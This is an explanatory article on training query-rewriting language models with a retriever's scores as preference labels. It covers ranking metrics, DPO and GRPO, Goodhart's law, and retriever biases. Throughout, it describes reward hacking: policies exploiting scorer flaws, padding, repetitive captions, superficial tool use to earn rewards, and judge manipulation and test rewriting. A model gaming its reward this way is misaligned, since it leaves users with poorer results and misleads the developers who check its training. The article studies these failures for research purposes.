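# Training language models on a retriever's judgments: how the scorer gets exploited and how to check its labels

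## How a retriever comes to supply preference labels

Training on a retriever's judgments means tuning a language model using a search system, instead of a person, to determine which of the model's outputs is better. It is usually used for query rewriting. When a user asks something vague, or a follow-up such as "what about for children?", the language model rewrites it as a self-contained search query. The search system runs several candidate rewrites against its collection, and the rewrite that brings back higher-scoring results is labeled as better. Training then makes the model more likely to write similar queries.

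The main reason to use a retriever's labels is cost. Preference training normally needs people to compare outputs. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models after pretraining, Lambert puts a typical contract for such data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out. A search engine can grade a rewrite in a fraction of a second. But its score is only a proxy for what the user needed, and a model trained on that score for long enough may learn to raise it without helping the user.

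From here on, the *policy* is the language model being trained. The *preference oracle* is whatever determines which of two outputs counts as better. The *training scorer* is the retriever or ranking model whose scores supply the reward or the preference labels.

### Retrievers and rerankers

A retriever scores the documents in a collection against a query and returns the highest-scoring ones. Sparse retrievers score by shared words. The standard example is BM25, for which Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, give this formula:

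$$\mathrm{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q\cap D}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\right)},\qquad \mathrm{IDF}(t)=\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}$$

The sum runs over the words that the query and document share. Here $f_t$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length, avgdl is the average length in the collection, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. The collection has $N$ documents, of which $n_t$ contain the word, so rare words add more to the score. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a document of average length with $k_1 = 1.2$, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence, 1.38 for two and 1.96 for ten, and it never exceeds 2.2. A passage that uses only the term "myocardial infarction" scores zero for the query "heart attack". Newer sparse retrievers such as SPLADE-v3 reduce this problem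 by using a neural network to predict the word weights, including weights for related words that the text does not contain.

Dense retrievers turn the query and document into separate vectors and score them by the vectors' similarity, often the cosine of the angle between them. Since a document's vector does not depend on the query, the system can compute all the document vectors in advance and then search for those nearest the query vector. A dense score is harder to check than a BM25 score because it does not split into contributions from single words, which in BM25 let a reader see how much each word added.

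A reranker is a model that reads a query and a document together and reorders a retriever's results. It needs a full pass for every query-document pair, which makes it too slow for a collection of millions of documents. Large search systems therefore use a retriever to select several hundred or a thousand candidates and apply the reranker only to those. A sparse retriever, a dense retriever or a reranker can serve as the training scorer.

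The choice of retriever matters because retrievers differ in quality and fail on different queries. Velev (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, tested 33 retrievers under the same conditions. On BEIR, a benchmark that spans many subject areas, BM25 scored 0.427 on NDCG, a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1 (explained below). SPLADE-v3 scored 0.508, and the best dense retriever, NV-Embed-v2, scored 0.612. But DPR, one of the earliest dense retrievers, scored only 0.251. Velev also found that retrievers that take a written instruction along with the query can be extremely sensitive to the instruction's wording. If such a retriever labels training data, rephrasing one line of the instruction may change which rewrites win.

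### Grading a ranked list

Several metrics summarise how good a ranked list is, and developers use them both to evaluate retrievers and to reward policies. Suppose that people have graded the passages in a small collection for one query. Passage B is highly relevant (grade 2), D and F are relevant (grade 1), and the rest are not relevant (grade 0). A retriever returns these five:

| Rank | Passage | Grade |
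|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 |
| 2 | B | 2 |
| 3 | C | 0 |
| 4 | D | 1 |
| 5 | E | 0 |

Recall@k is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top k. Two of the three are here, so Recall@5 is 2/3. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, here 1/2, and its mean over many queries is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, NDCG, takes account of both grade and position:

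$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{2^{\mathrm{rel}_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{NDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}$$

where $\mathrm{rel}_i$ is the grade at rank $i$ and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible order. The list above has a DCG of $3/\log_2 3 + 1/\log_2 5 = 2.32$. The ideal order (B, D, F) gives $3 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 4.13$, so NDCG@5 is 0.56.

Suppose a second rewrite of the same question swaps A and B. Recall@5 stays at 2/3, reciprocal rank doubles to 1, and NDCG@5 rises to 0.83. A developer who rewards MRR or NDCG would therefore prefer the second rewrite, while one who rewards Recall@5 would see a tie and have no preference to train on.

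All these numbers depend on the grades. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) notes that researchers in the field tend to avoid calling the grades "ground truth", because relevance judgments are opinions and assessors often disagree. Nobody can grade every passage for every query, and the standard evaluation programs count ungraded passages as not relevant. If 80% of the top ten results are ungraded, the measured share of relevant results cannot exceed 20%, however good the passages are.

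### From scores to training

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input, one labelled better and the other worse. Developers can label pairs automatically, and Lambert gives two examples: a correct solution to a maths problem is preferred to an incorrect one, and an answer that follows an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", which a few lines of code can check, is preferred to one that ignores it. A retriever can label pairs for search in a similar way, but its score only correlates with what the developer wants, whereas the lowercase check tests for it directly.

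The usual statistical model of such comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each output $y$ for an input $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance that one output wins depend on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The model suits human labellers, who split on close calls and so reveal that the calls are close. A retriever with fixed settings gives the same answer every time. Its labels contain no trace of how near the contest was unless the developer keeps the scores themselves.

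Training then looks for a policy $\pi_\theta$ that earns a high reward without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

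The same paper introduced DPO, a way to reach that objective without a separate reward model. The best policy for any reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every output to a given input. The extra term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes a difference, which leaves a loss that needs only the pairs. With $y_w$ for the winner, $y_l$ for the loser and $h(y)$ for the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, it reads:

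$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w)-h(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the winner and halving that of the loser lowers the loss to 0.63. The scorer affects this loss only by determining which output is $y_w$, so a rewrite that won narrowly has the same effect on training as one that won by a wide margin. If the label for a pair never varies, the loss keeps falling as the policy raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

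GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, works from scores instead of pairs. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, developed it for mathematical reasoning. For each question the policy produces a group of $G$ outputs, a scorer rates each one, and the advantage of output $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

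Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, with a cap on how much a single update can gain from changing a probability. The group average replaces the second network that older methods train. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question and put the KL penalty directly in the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give small differences in retrieval scores the same weight as large ones. Four rewrites with Recall@k of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Four rewrites with similarity scores of 0.810, 0.805, 0.805 and 0.800 get exactly the same advantages, although the gap between best and worst is a hundredth of the size and may be pure noise. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists this tendency for advantages to rise as the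 deviation within the group falls among the method's biases.

Some developers also drop the KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a method for teaching models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out of the objective. A rule-based program checks the output in that method, so the reward does not become much less accurate as the policy's style changes. A retriever's score may, and a developer who drops the penalty when training on that score removes the one term that keeps the policy close to ordinary queries.

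LarPO, short for "LLM Alignment as Retriever Preference Optimization", trains a language model on a reward model's rankings, not on a retriever's preferences as its name might suggest. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compare the language model to a retriever, since it picks likely responses out of the space of all possible ones, and the reward model to a reranker, since it reads prompt and response together. The policy generates ten responses per prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the ranking with loss functions borrowed from search research. The two reward models in the experiments, LLM-Blender and FsfairX, score chat responses. The reported gains, an average relative improvement of 38.9% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 13.7% on MixEval-Hard, are therefore evidence about ranking losses, not about whether a retriever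 is a good source of preference labels.

### What ties the label to human judgment

"The retriever prefers this rewrite" can mean different things, depending on which output of the search system the developer uses. The simplest label comes from the scorer's own relevance scores. The developer runs both rewrites, compares the scores of their top results, and labels the higher-scoring rewrite as better. Nobody looks at the query or the passages. Any human judgment comes from the retriever's training data, which contains less of it than it appears to. Lin, Nogueira and Yates explain that in MS MARCO, a large set of web searches widely used to train retrievers, people marked the relevant passages, but the "non-relevant" ones are a sample of BM25 results that nobody had marked. BM25 itself is a formula with two constants and has no training data.

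A policy that trains on the raw score can exploit any feature that raises it. BM25 is easy to exploit because each additional word in a query either adds to a document's score or leaves it unchanged, provided that the word occurs in fewer than half of the documents. A policy rewarded with the BM25 score of its top result can therefore gain by writing longer queries, whether or not the results improve. A learned scorer also has weak points, though they are less obvious. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when an AI judge replaces human annotators, the judge's blind spots carry over into the reward and the policy can learn to exploit them. The same reasoning applies to a neural retriever.

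A more robust label uses the rank of a gold passage, the passage that a dataset marks as relevant to the question. The better rewrite is the one that ranks this passage higher. RetPO, a method for conversational search, builds its preference pairs this way. A person has decided which passage is the right result, and the retriever only determines its rank. The policy gains nothing by inflating the scores of irrelevant passages, because that pushes the gold passage down, so the crude form of the long-query trick no longer works.

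Some narrower problems remain. If a rewrite finds a passage that is as good as the marked one or better, but nobody marked it, the rewrite loses the comparison, and the policy learns to aim for the marked passage. The policy may also pick up the vocabulary of the gold passages in its training collection, or put a guessed answer into the query because the answer's words happen to retrieve the right text. Both habits do raise the marked passage's rank with this retriever and collection, but either may fail with another. Preference labels are also statistically weak, because each one compares two rewrites on a single query, often using one person's mark. Lin, Nogueira and Yates report that when different assessors grade the same material, the scores of search systems shift a good deal but the order of the systems hardly changes, with rank correlations above 0.9. However, that result is for averages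 over many queries, so it doesn't show that individual preference labels are stable.

Companies with a working search product can mix scores with user clicks. Search engines have long used such behaviour, and Xu and colleagues credit part of the success of an earlier generation of ranking models to features built from browsing data. Unlike the other two labels, clicks come from real users with real needs. But people scan results from the top and give up as they go down, so a passage collects clicks partly because an earlier ranking put it first. They also click on a title before they have read the page. A rewrite that the policy has just produced has no click history, so its label may depend on the score alone. When the label is a weighted sum, the policy will tend to raise whichever part is easier to raise, and the developer's choice of weight determines how much the clicks still affect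 the label.

### Goodhart's law

Each of these labels is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law, as used here, is that a measure optimized hard tends to stop tracking what it was chosen to measure. In language model training, reward hacking means raising the training score by exploiting its errors instead of improving the intended result.

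In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide the law into four forms. In the most basic, the regressional form, selecting for a high score selects for error in the score as well as for quality. They hold that no choice of measure avoids this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best.

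A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose we generate 16 rewrites and keep the one with the highest score. Each score is the rewrite's true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

- The score has variance $1+1=2$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.414$.
- The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.766, so the winning score averages $1.414\times 1.766\approx 2.50$.
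- Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winner's expected quality is 1.25.

Half of the apparent gain is error. Selecting by score is still better than picking a rewrite at random, which gives an expected quality of 0, but a perfect scorer would have found a rewrite with a quality of 1.77. The noisy scorer needs about 100 samples to match that, and by then the winning score is 3.55. In the same model, if the developer draws two rewrites at random and labels the pair by score, the label is wrong one time in four.

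Because the errors in this example are normal, more selection always brings more quality, though less than the score suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model of goal plus error and finds that the result depends on the tail of the error distribution. If huge errors are common enough, with a power-law tail thicker than that of quality, then among the top scores a higher score goes with lower quality. A scorer with one rare flaw that yields an enormous score would behave more like this thick-tailed case than the normal one.

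Training also differs from picking the best of 16 because its results depend on whether the labeling errors follow a pattern. Errors unrelated to anything in the text largely cancel over many pairs, since they give the policy nothing to learn. But if a retriever consistently overrates queries of a certain length or form, the policy will learn to write more of them. Mislabeling a quarter of the pairs at random may therefore do less damage than mislabeling a twentieth in the same direction.

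The extremal form arises when optimization pushes the policy outside the range where the score was known to work. Retriever developers test on queries that people type. A policy trained on the score can produce strings of keywords that no user would write, and good results on ordinary queries are no evidence that the retriever scores those strings correctly. The KL penalty mainly guards against this form and does little about errors that already occur in ordinary text.

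In the causal form, the score is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it, so raising the score leaves quality unchanged. Gao and colleagues (2022) use answer length as their example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where they also measured how training past the useful point lowers true quality. Informative answers tend to be long. A reward model that has learned to favor length will reward padding, which makes an answer longer but no more informative. The same problem can occur with search queries. People who know a subject use its technical terms and also find what they need, but adding those terms to a beginner's question doesn't tell a policy what the beginner meant.

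The adversarial form needs a second party with aims of its own. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see it in 2022, because the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a scorer on purpose, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. By April 2026, Wang and colleagues were listing manipulation of judges, concealed errors and the rewriting of tests among the typical patterns of reward hacking. In search, the second party can also be a website owner who wants to rank well. Owners who learn which passages a retriever favours can write pages to suit it, and a policy that trains on that retriever's scores will then learn to write queries that find those pages.

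## What dense retrievers reward besides relevance

A policy trained on a dense retriever's scores could learn the retriever's consistent errors. To find these errors, researchers change one feature of a document, keep the answer, and check whether the score changes. They have found that dense retrievers give higher scores to documents that are short, give the answer early, or use the query's exact wording, and in many cases to documents that a language model wrote.

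### What a single vector leaves out

A dense retriever's encoder computes a vector for each word or word fragment in a text and then reduces them to a single vector. Some encoders average the vectors, while others keep only the vector of a special marker at the start, which is trained to represent the whole text.

Averaging can bury a relevant sentence. Suppose a document has nine sentences, each with a vector of length 1, and the vectors are all perpendicular because the sentences have nothing in common. The query matches one sentence perfectly, so that sentence alone has a cosine similarity of 1 with the query. The average of the nine vectors has a length of 1/3 and a dot product of 1/9 with the query, so the whole document's cosine similarity is only 1/3. The loss is smaller in real documents because their sentences overlap more. But *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) describes the same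 effect in long documents, and notes that it has little to do with how much text an encoder can take in. Modern encoders routinely process 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, so an answer can fit in the input and still barely affect the vector.

A single vector also often fails to capture word order, which property belongs to which object, and what a negation applies to, according to *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026). "Hotels without a pool" may therefore get nearly the same vector as "hotels with a pool". If a policy's rewrite drops "without", the retriever's label may not penalize the change.

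There is also a limit on how many different result sets a retriever can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower bound on the number of dimensions $d$ that a retriever needs if some query is to return each possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$:

$$d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

If every document in a query's set must outscore every document outside it by at least $2\gamma$, then two queries that return different sets must have vectors at least $2\gamma$ apart. Only a limited number of vectors that far apart fit on a sphere. With a margin of 0.2 and a million documents, the lower bound is 425 dimensions for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Web-scale systems mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions. The true requirement is higher than the bound. When Weller and colleagues dropped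 the language model and fitted the vectors directly to the test, returning every pair from 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, while the bound is 4.

Users never ask for every possible combination, so the bound doesn't show that a retriever fails on the queries people type. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary kind of query, such as "a jacket in red or orange, and in wool or fleece", where a product must meet several conditions and can meet each in several ways. They proved that for one family of such queries, the size of a single vector must grow exponentially with the number of conditions. A multi-vector retriever, which keeps a vector for each token and matches each query vector to the closest one in the document, needs only polynomial growth.

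Their benchmark of 50,000 invented products has many near misses that violate only a few conditions. Multi-vector models scored about twice as high on it as single-vector ones, even after both had trained on the task. The gap remained in a model that learns both kinds of vector together, so different training can't explain it. On Weller and colleagues' earlier benchmark, by contrast, later researchers had closed much of the gap with task-specific training. A policy that rewrites shopping queries could probably drop one of the user's conditions with little loss in score, because the near misses would score about as well as the right products.

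### Short documents, early answers and literal matches

The most direct tests come from *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025). They use Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators have marked individual facts, such as where Albert Einstein was educated. A template turns each fact into a question. The researchers chose questions that exactly one sentence in the article answers, so they could move that sentence, shorten the text around it or replace it. Each test used 250 questions, and for each question the retriever scored two documents that differed in one feature.

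Every retriever gave a lower score when the answer sentence moved away from the start of the document. The answer sentence alone scored higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of the article. Adding two sentences that named the subject but added nothing to the answer raised the score more than adding two neutral sentences did. Retrievers also scored documents higher when they used the same form of a name as the question, for example when both used "US" rather than one using "US" and the other "United States".

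Fayyaz and colleagues report these results as paired t-statistics, which measure how consistent a difference is. Dragon+, one of the stronger retrievers in the study, had a t-statistic of 16.6 for short names. With 250 pairs, that means the average score difference was about 1.05 times the standard deviation of the differences. Length, position and wording were the most damaging biases.

In another test, the researchers replaced the answer sentence with a different sentence about the same subject. Most retrievers trained on labelled searches scored the document with the answer higher, though by less than one would hope. The version of Contriever trained without labels tended to score the document without the answer higher.

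The researchers then combined the biases. One document repeated the subject's name twice and added a sentence that mentioned the subject without answering the question. The other contained the answer, with the same four sentences from an unrelated article before and after it. Contriever scored the document with the answer higher for 1 of 250 questions, and Dragon+ did for 3. The best result was 20 of 250 (8.0%), from ReasonIR-8B. ColBERTv2, a multi-vector retriever, reached 7.6%, so keeping more vectors did not solve this problem.

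These percentages come from documents built to mislead a retriever, so we can't infer much from them about ordinary search. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Dragon+ reached a Recall@10 of 0.74 in a collection of 2.7 million passages. But people who want a page to rank well can exploit such weaknesses, and researchers have studied attacks on search systems extensively.

Of the features in these tests, a policy that rewrites queries controls only the wording of the query, and choosing the name that the documents use is often a good way to search. But the retriever's biases toward short documents and early answers still affect the policy's labels. Suppose one rewrite finds a long article that answers the question in its sixth paragraph, and another finds a two-line stub that repeats the subject's name. If the label is based on the retriever's raw score, the rewrite that found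 the stub may well get the better one. Basing the label on the rank of a gold passage protects against this to the extent that the gold passage is itself easy to retrieve. If that passage is long and its answer comes late, a good rewrite can still get the worse label.

### Text that a language model wrote

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a further bias, toward text from language models. The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite every document in SciFact (5,183 scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (109,739 Wikipedia documents), so that each original had a machine-written version with the same meaning. When they searched the human and machine versions separately, the results were about equally good. On SciFact, the dense retriever ANCE had an NDCG@1 of 0.387 on the human text and 0.410 on the machine text.

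When Dai and colleagues mixed human documents with machine-rewritten versions of them, all four dense retrievers tended to rank the machine versions higher, on both collections. ANCE's NDCG@1 was 0.153 when only human documents counted as correct and 0.247 when only machine documents did. They express this gap as a percentage of the average of the two scores, here −47%, where a negative number means that machine text ranks higher. BM25 had a positive gap, +24% on SciFact, perhaps because people write queries in words closer to those of human documents. This gap disappeared at the top rank when ChatGPT did the rewriting. Rerankers had larger negative gaps than the retrievers, with monoT5 reaching −67% when it reordered BM25's top 100 results.

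Greater relevance probably doesn't explain why the machine versions ranked higher. The researchers showed annotators 50 queries from each collection with both versions of the document, without saying which was which. The majority judged the two equally relevant for every SciFact query and for 98% of the NQ320K queries. The annotators were the researchers themselves and their colleagues, and 50 queries per collection is a small sample, but a relevance gap large enough to explain the rankings would probably have shown up.

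The cause is more contested. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) attribute it to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, which is usually low for machine-written text. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different sampling temperatures, since a higher temperature makes word choice more random and so raises perplexity. The average score ANCE gave the rewrites fell as their average perplexity rose, with correlations below −0.8 on three datasets. They also offer a theorem that, under certain conditions, changes to a document's vector that lower its perplexity also raise its retrieval score. One condition is that retrieval training preserves the match between the encoder and the part of the model that predicts words.

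They estimated the causal effect of perplexity on the relevance score with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote the document, and the second predicts the relevance score from the predicted perplexity. The effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. But this method assumes authorship affects the score only through perplexity. Since there are only two kinds of author, the estimate amounts to the gap in their average scores divided by the gap in their average perplexities. If machine text scores higher because it is more focused or uses different words, the regression will still attribute the higher score to perplexity.

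Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original bias for three of the four dense retrievers and copied the published numbers for the fourth, whose settings were not available. They then pointed out that all four had trained on MS MARCO, the large set of web searches. When they tested retrievers at other stages of training, the bias changed direction. These are their results for Contriever at the top rank, on the same scale as before:

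| Contriever's training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| Without relevance labels | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| Then on MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% |
| Then on the test domain, human text | −16.5% | +96.4% |
| Then on the test domain, machine text | −57.1% | −49.7% |

The study's other runs are less convincing. One version of AugTriever, another retriever it tested, still ranked human text slightly higher on NQ320K after training on MS MARCO, although the paper says this training consistently produces the opposite preference. But the run also damaged the retriever, lowering its NDCG@1 for human SciFact documents from 0.217 to 0.030. At that level, a few queries determine which kind of text scores higher.

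Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, provide much broader evidence for the same conclusion. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels ranked machine text above human text in all 70 retriever-dataset combinations, and 61 of those differences were statistically significant. The researchers then trained three unsupervised encoders on MS MARCO. One of them, SimCSE, went from ranking human text higher on 13 datasets to ranking machine text higher on 13. Machine versions are often shorter, which alone could raise their scores, but the five label-trained retrievers still ranked them higher after the researchers lengthened them.

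The training data may explain why dense retrievers score machine text higher than human text. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer words. Machine text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns these features as a shortcut to relevance will favor machine text even if it was not trained on any. The encoder's vectors are consistent with this explanation. On average, the shift from a non-relevant passage to a relevant one points in a similar direction to the shift from a human passage to its machine version.

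To test the role of perplexity, Xion and Nejdl checked whether each retriever gave its higher score to the twin that was more predictable to its own encoder. Agreement was near or below the 50% expected by chance, and only 42.2% for Contriever on SciFact. Some of the disagreement may be measurement error, because they measured predictability by attaching BERT's word-prediction layer to an encoder that had since changed. Huang and colleagues found correlations between perplexity and score of −0.02 to −0.03 across 57.6 million query-document pairs, which are statistically significant but account for about a thousandth of the variation in scores. Perplexity is probably a small part of the shortcut.

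Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, found that retrievers trained on labelled searches also favor some documents regardless of the query. These documents tend to be complete, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics. Niche, fragmentary or highly technical documents are harder to find even when relevant, because annotators rarely get to judge them. A policy trained on such a retriever's raw scores may learn to turn specialist questions into more general ones.

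A developer can't predict the direction of these biases from the type of retriever alone. Of the general-purpose embedding models Huang and colleagues tested, GTE ranked machine text higher on 13 of 14 datasets, while BCE ranked human text higher on 12. Correcting the scores afterwards is also unreliable. *Perplexity Trap* proposes subtracting the estimated effect of perplexity from each score. On one dataset, this moved ANCE's bias from −21% to +35%, making it larger and reversing its direction.

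### From an error in the scorer to an exploit

None of these experiments trained a policy. They show that a scorer makes certain errors on text the researchers chose, not that a policy will find those errors. A policy may never exploit a flaw if training is short, if the KL penalty keeps it near ordinary text, or if it doesn't control the feature in question. To establish an exploit, researchers have to train a policy on the scorer and show that its outputs move toward the flaw, so that the score rises while an independent measure of quality stalls or falls. In TikTok's query rewriter, a deployed policy exploited lexical overlap in this way.

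A policy has more freedom when the scorer embeds the policy's own text, because the policy can then choose the length, order and phrasing, which all mattered in the tests above. Image captioning was an early example. CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, places images and texts in a shared vector space, so the similarity between an image and a caption can serve as a reward without a human-written reference caption.

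Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, trained a captioner using CLIP's score as the reward. The captions became more specific and made it easier for a search system to find the right image, but they also became ungrammatical and repetitive. CLIP had learned to match captions to images, a task for which grammar hardly matters, so its score did little to penalize these faults, and training the captioner on that score exploited the weakness. The researchers repaired the reward by training CLIP's text encoder to recognize captions whose words had been repeated, removed or shuffled. In their human evaluation, annotators strongly preferred captions from CLIP-rewarded training to those from models trained to match reference captions.

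In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) finetuned a captioner by rewarding it when a CLIP-based retriever could use its caption to pick the right image out of a set. The new captions resembled human ones slightly less than before on the dataset that the original captioner had trained on, but more on unfamiliar datasets. The researchers then asked people to pick out the right image themselves, using images from Conceptual Captions, a collection that takes its captions from web pages. People did better with the new captions than with either the original captioner's or the ones that came with the images. In this case, text that helped the retriever also helped people, at least with the task that the reward represented. This doesn't show that people would prefer the captions for other purposes.

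### Similarity to a reference answer

More recent work applies the idea to text alone. The policy writes an answer, an encoder embeds it along with a reference answer, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Few of these papers test whether the policy exploits the encoder.

In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, Plashchinsky (2025) trained two versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on five tasks such as naming the opposite of an adjective and copying a sentence exactly. The reference answers came from GPT-4o mini. The similarity reward rose during training, while the reward of a baseline trained only on exact matches stayed near zero. But the two curves measure different things. A similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 on the copying task doesn't show how many copies were exact. On the opposites task, an encoder may place "hot" close to "cold", so repeating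 the adjective from the prompt could earn much of the reward. Counting the correct answers from both policies would show whether training on similarity produced more of them.

The results on a fifth task, rewriting a positive sentence as a negative one, are more suspicious. The reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the variety of the policy's outputs fell almost to nothing. The policy could have settled on one stock negative sentence, or it could have learned a narrow but legitimate way of doing the task. Plashchinsky acknowledges that generic or templated responses could exploit the reward, and the study had no human evaluation. A stronger KL penalty and the usual cap on how much one update can gain might have limited an exploit, but the study used a very light penalty and no cap.

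Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a test in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. They used GRPO to teach Qwen3-4B, a Chinese language model, to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. The reward came from an encoder that gives similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in either language, so they expected the policy to earn rewards for mixing the two. They added a second reward for staying in one language, which a simple program can check from the writing system. They report that without this second reward, the policy often produced mixed text.

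They describe this as reward hacking, but their results don't quite establish it. The only run without the language check also rewarded BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference, so no run rewarded similarity alone. The run without the check ended with a similarity of 0.23, far below the model's 0.56 before reinforcement learning. If the same encoder produced both numbers, a policy that had learned to exploit it should have ended with a high similarity. The failure looks more like unstable training than reward hacking, although the language check clearly helped.

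The main run shows little sign of overoptimization. BLEU on translation rose from 0.395 to 0.452 even though the policy received no reward for it. The policy reached a similarity of 0.72, while ordinary supervised training on the same data reached 0.83, so the policy could have scored much higher. Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged quality by comparing the outputs in pairs. It chose the similarity-trained model's headlines 51.2% of the time and the supervised model's 35.1%, but for translations it chose the supervised model 59.2% of the time and the similarity-trained model 33.5%. Zhang and colleagues call the headlines "more human-preferred", although no people rated them.

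Similarity can also be one reward among several, which makes its effect harder to isolate. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a small model to solve math problems by writing programs in Prolog, a language based on logical rules. Two of their three reward schemes included the similarity between the model's program and a reference program. The reward hacking they found involved the reward for correct answers. Models tuned for correctness reasoned in ordinary language and used Prolog only for the last calculation, which earned the reward without producing the checkable program the researchers wanted. Similarity to the reference program was also one of the evaluation measures, and the scheme that scored best on it was one of the two that rewarded it. A model that imitated the vocabulary of the reference programs without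 their logic could have scored well on both the similarity reward and the evaluation measure.

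## Query rewrites labelled by where the right passage lands

RetPO labels as preferred whichever query rewrite leads the retriever to rank the gold passage higher. *Ask Optimal Questions* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and tests it with more than one retriever, so it is a good case for seeing what a model learns from such labels.

### How RetPO builds its pairs

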